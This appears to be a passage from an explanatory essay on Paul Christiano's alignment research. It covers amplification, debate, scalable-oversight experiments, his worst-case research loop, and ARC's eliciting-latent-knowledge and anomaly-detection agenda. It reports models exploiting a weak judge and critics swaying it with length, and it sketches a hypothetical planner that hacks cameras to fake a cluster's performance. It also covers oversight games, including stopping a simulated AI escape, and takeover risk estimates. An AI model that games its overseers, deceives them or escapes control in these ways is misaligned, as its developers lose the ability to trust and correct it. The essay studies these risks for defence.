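A network trained by amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a network trained on the correct answers. The second network needed tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification needed only thousands of examples of how to divide a question. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question. If that ratio stayed the same as systems grew, amplification would fail Christiano's later requirement that the share of resources used for alignment fall toward zero. But the ratio compares amplification with training on correct answers, which nobody has for the tasks amplification is meant for.

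A more serious limitation is that H was a hand-written algorithm. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments don't show whether people can divide up interesting real tasks. They thought people probably can, partly because the division doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of X working together do even 10% better than one, X has something to learn from. The transit question seems to divide naturally into costs, risks and benefits to different groups of riders. It is less clear how anyone would divide up a skill that people learn by practice and can't put into words.

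Debate is a related way of helping a person judge what they couldn't judge alone. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. In an idealised version with perfect players, a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which includes working out who wins many complicated games. If the judge reads only a single argument, they can settle only questions in NP, the class whose answers have short proofs, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller. In a modest first experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier, each trying to convince it that the digit was the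 one they claimed. With six pixels showing, this raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Would it work the first time?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought amplification was unlikely to work. MIRI (2018) published his critique that May, along with Christiano's replies, and the two later continued the argument in public.

Yudkowsky did not expect a complicated recursive scheme to work on the first or even the tenth attempt, with only about six extra months to fix it. He thought a careful team might have no more time than that, because other teams would be pressing ahead without such a scheme. He also doubted the starting point, a network trained on labelled examples. Such a network mostly does what the examples call for, but it has odd exceptions, and a powerful system will generate the unusual inputs that expose them. He thought an agent with such flaws couldn't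 be trusted to train its successor. More generally, he distrusted any plan to reach a distant goal by many small steps when nobody knows how to reach it directly. He argued that people who understand aerodynamics build an aeroplane rather than try to assemble one out of birds.

Christiano replied that the scheme doesn't have to work the first time, because researchers can try it on many small systems whose failures harm nobody. He compared it to writing a cryptography library, which takes a lot of work at first and probably some repairs the first few times anyone scales it up. After that, people can use longer keys as computers get faster without redesigning the library. To handle the odd exceptions, he planned to keep training on the unusual inputs that the system produced. He also thought the system only had to avoid mistakes that people could never recover from, which he hoped it could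 do by a wide margin. It didn't have to match human intentions exactly.

Christiano put the chance that alignment scales in this way at more than a third, and thought Yudkowsky was over 90% confident that it doesn't. So he also thought it quite possible that alignment would need constant improvised work, which is why he was interested in institutions that could support that work.

Christiano's reply is convincing for failures that show up in small systems, but less so for failures that begin only once a system is very capable or that its overseers can't recognise. He later described how amplification might fail.

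### Scalable oversight in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now group amplification and debate under the name "scalable oversight", but "scalable" here doesn't mean quite what Christiano meant by it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the term. In 2016, Amodei and several co-authors, including Christiano, used it for the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues used it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Both definitions describe a problem, whereas Christiano called a technique scalable if it works at least as well when AI improves. RLHF is a good solution to the 2016 problem, since people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, but it isn't scalable in Christiano's sense.

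In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) do use the word much as he did. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, had doubted Christiano's strict requirements. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems, and the model in training soon overtook it. The ordinary set-up rewarded the model when the judge accepted its answer. In the debate set-up, the same model also played a critic, rewarded when the judge rejected the answer. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

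Without the critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. The critic kept accuracy near its peak for much longer and raised the peak slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. A model rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3%. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than raising the peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

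In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because their length swayed the judge, so the researchers imposed a word limit. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably go wrong in this way by default. Yudkowsky could point out that the scheme did not work the first time, and Christiano could point out that researchers fixed it in the laboratory without much difficulty. But the researchers could check the fix much more easily because they knew the right answers, and nobody will know the right answers on the tasks where debate is most needed.

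A critic also helps only some judges. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic made the weaker model clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. With only five pairs tested, this pattern is plausible but not established.

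The best recent evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. Combining several people's votes after debate, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse.

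A wider gap between judge and AI makes oversight harder. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge further, the model learned to fool it sooner, though an extra round of debate could make up for this. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effect of the gap across many models, using four games in which a "guard" tries to thwart a misbehaving opponent. It then calculated how well oversight would work if each model, once overseen, became the guard for a stronger one, much as in ALBA. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time would all succeed only 51% of the time.

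They considered a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating, which means that people comparing two models' answers would prefer the stronger model's about ten times out of eleven. Even with the best number of links, the chain succeeded in an estimated 13.5% of cases when the guards had to identify a secret killer in the party game Mafia, 10.0% when they had to find sabotage hidden in a program, and 9.4% when they had to stop a simulated AI from escaping. The success rate was highest for debate, at 51.7%, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by flipping a coin.

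The success rates fall further as the gap grows, so none of the four is scalable in Christiano's sense if the overseers don't improve. In every game except the one about sabotage, guards gained more from general ability than their opponents did, so oversight would get easier if both improved at the same pace. These are extrapolations from simple games in which the researchers told the models to misbehave. The games also don't test amplification, because each guard worked without a person or a team of assistants.

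Within about five years, RLHF went from training a simulated robot to do backflips to training commercial language models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

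## From pessimistic assumptions to the worst case

In the stance post, Christiano wanted researchers to make their assumptions more pessimistic step by step. In *My research methodology* (2021), he started from the worst case instead. He looked for a competitive training method that, whatever turned out to be true of neural networks, would avoid "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. He would reject any method if he could tell a plausible story in which it was uncompetitive or led to egregious misalignment.

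This is a much higher standard than working in practice, and Christiano acknowledged that it might be impossible to meet. But he thought it could make the research easier. Thinking of one way a method could fail often takes less time than finding out how a real network will behave, so researchers can discard bad ideas quickly. They can also test a method on simple, extreme toy cases, which are easy to reason about, because a method that is supposed to work everywhere has to work there too. A method that survives a wide range of imagined failures also has a good chance of working on future AI, even if nobody can say what that AI will be like.

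A commenter on the post pointed out that the gain in speed applies only to rejecting methods, since one failure story is enough to reject a method but accepting it means ruling out every plausible story. Christiano had a more modest target, a method for which people had looked hard for a failure story and couldn't find one. He put the chance of finding such a method at 25–50%. In *AMA*, an online question session that April, he described this as perhaps his biggest disagreement with the people around him, who mostly doubted that he would succeed but were glad he was trying.

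Christiano admitted that his optimism was largely intuitive. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't, and he thought worst-case alignment was more like those problems than like messy practical ones. The big difference is that nobody has stated the alignment problem precisely. He compared this situation to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only later arrived at formal definitions of security.

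### The loop

Christiano's procedure has roughly these steps:

1. Choose an unaligned AI design as a benchmark, and propose an algorithm that would match it while staying aligned.
2. Tell a story in which the algorithm leads to egregious misalignment or becomes uncompetitive. If no story comes to mind, make the algorithm more precise, which makes failures easier to find.
3. Add detail to the story. If the details contradict each other or known facts about the world, revise the story or drop it.
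4. If the story holds, repair the algorithm or invent another that avoids the failure.
5. If no repair comes to mind, go back to the story and consider adding an explicit assumption about the world that rules it out.
6. If every algorithm still fails, combine the stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible.

If a precise algorithm survives all this, researchers should build it and see how it works. Christiano counted the last step as a second kind of victory, because it could show which facts about the world any working method must rely on. One assumption he was willing to add is "strategy stealing", roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain influence.

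### A planner and its cameras

His simplest example is an AI that sees through cameras and controls motors. Developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and the developers train a second model to predict the ratings. To do a job, the AI searches for the series of actions whose predicted video would get the highest rating.

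Suppose the job is to design a computing cluster, which people rate by its results on speed tests. The first model comes to understand computers better than the raters do. One of the plans it can evaluate opens a security hole through a few configuration options and sends an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. The attacker takes over the cameras and the test results, and the video shows a cluster faster than anyone could build. If the raters would give the best honest design 8 out of 10 and the fake 10, the search picks the fake. This can happen without anyone programming the AI to deceive people. More ratings wouldn't help, because every rater would see the same convincing video.

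Christiano suggested adding details like these to test whether the story is consistent. One could also specify the search algorithm or the share of the budget spent on human ratings. He saw nothing in the story that contradicted what he knew about the world. He thought this kind of failure was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain and perhaps a long way off. Because the story was plausible, he concluded that human feedback alone can't handle the worst case and went on to the next algorithm.

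Amplification is a natural fix, since AI assistants could warn the raters about the email. In Christiano's story of how it fails, the AI has knowledge that the assistants can't reach. The AI might find a good model of physics by searching through a huge number of candidates, then use it to predict things no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. The search is too complex to divide among assistants, and it produces too many intermediate results to store in the trained network. The overseers fall behind their competitors if they refuse to rely on the model, but if they rely on it, the AI may find a plan that hacks the cameras through events they can't check.

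In imitative generalization, developers search only for models that a person can understand, perhaps with assistants' help, and can use to predict the same data. In Christiano's first story of how this could fail, an AI simulated the world atom by atom. It could predict the video without any account of how atoms relate to the things people care about, so nothing in the search would require one. The story was inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer. But the same problem arose when he replaced the atoms with concepts that were merely alien to people, so he went back to improving the algorithm.

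### Objections to working from the worst case

Christiano largely accepted the objection that nobody can design a working algorithm on paper. He wanted theory to produce a credible proposal, after which he expected the applied work to outweigh the theory by orders of magnitude. Experiments would have to show, for example, whether an aligned system costs 1.01 times as much as the benchmark or 101 times. He didn't expect a proof of safety. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that theory would yield no big insights and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theory and empirical work to go on in parallel. This approach keeps much of the advice in the stance post, but it no longer uses experiments to decide which ideas deserve attention first.

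Critics also found the imagined AIs unrealistic, since real networks don't simulate physics from the bottom up or reason from a list of axioms. Christiano replied that capable networks will probably do many things that resemble simple reasoning, including logical deduction and modelling physics at some level of abstraction. He had seen no alignment technique that works because a network is complicated, so he doubted that a technique that fails on simple reasoning would work on messy reasoning.

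The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that Christiano founded in 2021, goes further and acknowledges that its method may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. For example, a technique might rely on current systems having learned human concepts from human text. It would fail in a story about an AI with alien concepts, so the loop would reject it even if it worked on every system anyone was going to build.

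Rohin Shah liked the approach but asked how Christiano knew when a story was strong enough to abandon an algorithm. An early objection was that amplification would struggle to translate between two languages if the people involved knew only one. Shah thought the later story about inaccessible knowledge was mostly a clearer and more general version of that objection, and wondered what had changed. Christiano answered that his bar was low, and that he treated a story as plausible until someone showed otherwise. He had always been able to tell a failure story about amplification, but until mid-2017 he had hoped that something like it would work without too many big changes, because he thought the learning could take place inside the amplified system.

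So Christiano didn't always look for a new algorithm when he found a failure story, and he acknowledged that there is no clear line between changing an algorithm and replacing it. Shah also thought that someone could always tell the story that nobody fully controls what a network learns, so it might do something terrible in a new situation. Christiano answered that he would keep asking for specifics, such as what the network has learned and why that leads it to kill people, until the story either turned out to be implausible or seemed convincing enough. He agreed that this takes discretion. The method depends heavily on judgement, so two careful researchers could reach different verdicts on the same algorithm.

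Wei Dai asked why the history of cryptography didn't make Christiano more pessimistic, given that systems with supposed proofs of security have turned out to be breakable. Christiano suspected that theorists could usually have described the attacks in advance, and that the systems' builders hadn't made security a priority. He said he might change his mind if someone showed him cases where careful analyses had gone wrong in subtle ways. He didn't have a survey of such cases, which matters because his method treats a long failure to find a problem as evidence that there isn't one.

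Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's original description of egregious misalignment as an extreme and somewhat strange failure that people should be able to avoid whatever the facts turn out to be. Yudkowsky thought this was a bizarre way to describe something they both regarded as the default result of optimising for almost anything. He feared that newcomers would think it happens only if someone adds unusual code, when nobody could write code that would prevent it.

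Christiano changed the sentence but defended the idea behind it with an analogy. If opening a compressed file makes a computer record its owner's keystrokes and send them to a stranger, that is a strange and extreme failure that good code should rule out, even though it tends to happen when nobody takes precautions. He meant that the failure is so far from what anyone wants that people can hope to exclude it even in the worst case. He also denied that trying to build useful AI has the same default result as optimising for almost anything. The analogy clarifies his meaning, but it supports only the hope that a solution exists. It doesn't show that anyone is close to one, which was Yudkowsky's complaint.

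### Getting a model to report what it knows

In the camera example, the AI predicts the fake video because its model of the world includes a fact the raters don't know, that someone will tamper with the camera. ARC's first major project, described in its 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, was to find a way to make a model report such facts. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, also uses the example of a tampered security camera to explain the problem.

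In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Developers could train a "reporter", an addition to the network that reads its internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. In all those cases, an honest reporter, which translates what the AI knows, gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the vault on video would believe. The two differ only when the video is misleading, which is when people need the truth. ARC considered many ways to favour the honest reporter, and for each one could describe a scenario in which it failed.

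ARC's next idea was to ask why the video shows a diamond. Normally it does so because a diamond is in the vault. If the camera shows one for some other reason, such as a picture in front of the lens, a good explanation of the normal case wouldn't cover it, and the system could raise an alarm. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Mark Xu, an ARC researcher, explained on AXRP in 2023 how it connects to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which set out to make heuristic mathematical reasoning precise. A heuristic argument gives a reason to expect a result without proving it, typically by assuming that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

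The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of what such an argument could do. Suppose that a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Researchers would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to measure that directly, but they can estimate the three separate chances with about three million. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true chance is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate, so an adequate explanation has to include any connection between the conditions.

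### What now counts as progress

Since 2025, ARC has judged its methods by whether they do at least as well as random sampling. Its conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every neural network has a reasonably short explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output as accurately as running it on random inputs, in about the same time. If the time allows for 1/ε² runs, the requirement is

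average squared error ≤ ε² × average variance of the output.

With time for 10,000 runs, ε is 0.01. If the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its variance is 0.25, so the algorithm's typical error can be at most about 0.005. ARC requires the algorithm to do this well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer.

The estimate must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC can't yet define exactly. It means working from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried so far, and a simple argument from its structure predicts an average of 0. A sampler would estimate 1. A mechanistic algorithm would correct its estimate for only those 100 inputs, leaving it near 0 until it found a reason in the network's structure to change it. This caution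 makes sense for an AI that might behave well only on inputs that resemble a test.

By late 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a method for random half-spaces, that is, for estimating how often a random point satisfies a list of random conditions. It also had evidence of success on random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simple layered networks with untrained weights. The method tracks averages, variances and more complicated correlations from one layer to the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) then gave a theorem for very wide networks, and ARC launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms.

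This is measurable progress, which ARC's earlier work mostly lacked, but it is still far from the worst case. The theorem requires good estimates only on average over random weights, and trained weights are far from random. ARC had made only partial progress on networks with one trained layer. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the models in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, would be a huge milestone. One AlgZoo model has 432 parameters, while the largest AI systems have trillions.

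*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by an ARC researcher, describes the hoped-for plan. Software would monitor a model during training, record each new structure as it forms, use those records to estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour, and train the model to reduce that estimate. The researcher acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into useful advice, and that continued failure there would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent very little time on real-world data. Work on mechanistic anomaly detection is mostly on hold because nobody has managed to state the problem as a precise conjecture.

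David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that an explanation of a model's performance in training could leave out a hidden plan to deceive people, because the plan may contribute nothing to that performance. He doesn't see how to make sure the plan is included without also explaining countless irrelevant details. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of his questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

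ARC has also relaxed the limit on how much overhead alignment may add. It would accept an explanation that takes as long to find as the network takes to train, and considers the resulting 100% overhead small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. Alignment would then use half of the combined resources at every scale, whereas Christiano's 2017 criterion required its share to fall towards zero.

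### Leaving theory and returning

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In the comments on *My research methodology*, he recalled that he had begun to move from theory to applied work in 2016 because he wanted to help get the applied work started. His theoretical views changed more slowly after that. By early 2018 he thought amplification needed more fundamental additions, but he continued applied work for about three more years. He denied that he returned to theory because he had decided the algorithms weren't ready. He also knew plenty of people who thought he had been wrong to leave theory when he did and would be wrong to go back.

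He later worked for the US government's AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director, but he still advises the government one day a week. In September he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. In his government role he stays out of matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, and that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion.

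Christiano still holds some of his views from 2016. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he judges that his old account of prosaic AI describes the systems of 2026 well, and he expects even smaller changes between those systems and broadly superhuman AI. He still wants methods that keep up as AI scales, and is prepared to give up on any that scales less well than training.

His view of how important it is to understand networks has changed more. In 2016 he was willing to leave a network's workings obscure, but he now thinks this obscurity is at the root of the alignment problem. He also says he underrated scientific understanding then, and that it should make up the large majority of alignment work. This brings him closer to MIRI, though he still wants to work with the networks that training produces. He doesn't need people to be able to read the explanations of how these networks work, which may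 be as large and baffling as the networks themselves.

Christiano presents ARC's work as a backup in case existing methods break down. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance of that happening before AI is broadly superhuman. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

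The 10% isn't directly comparable with the 25–50% from 2021, which had no deadline and required only a method that looked sound on paper. Shah had seen no fair prospect of learning that the old requirements couldn't be met, but with the new bet, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC's researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months if their approach is going to fail.
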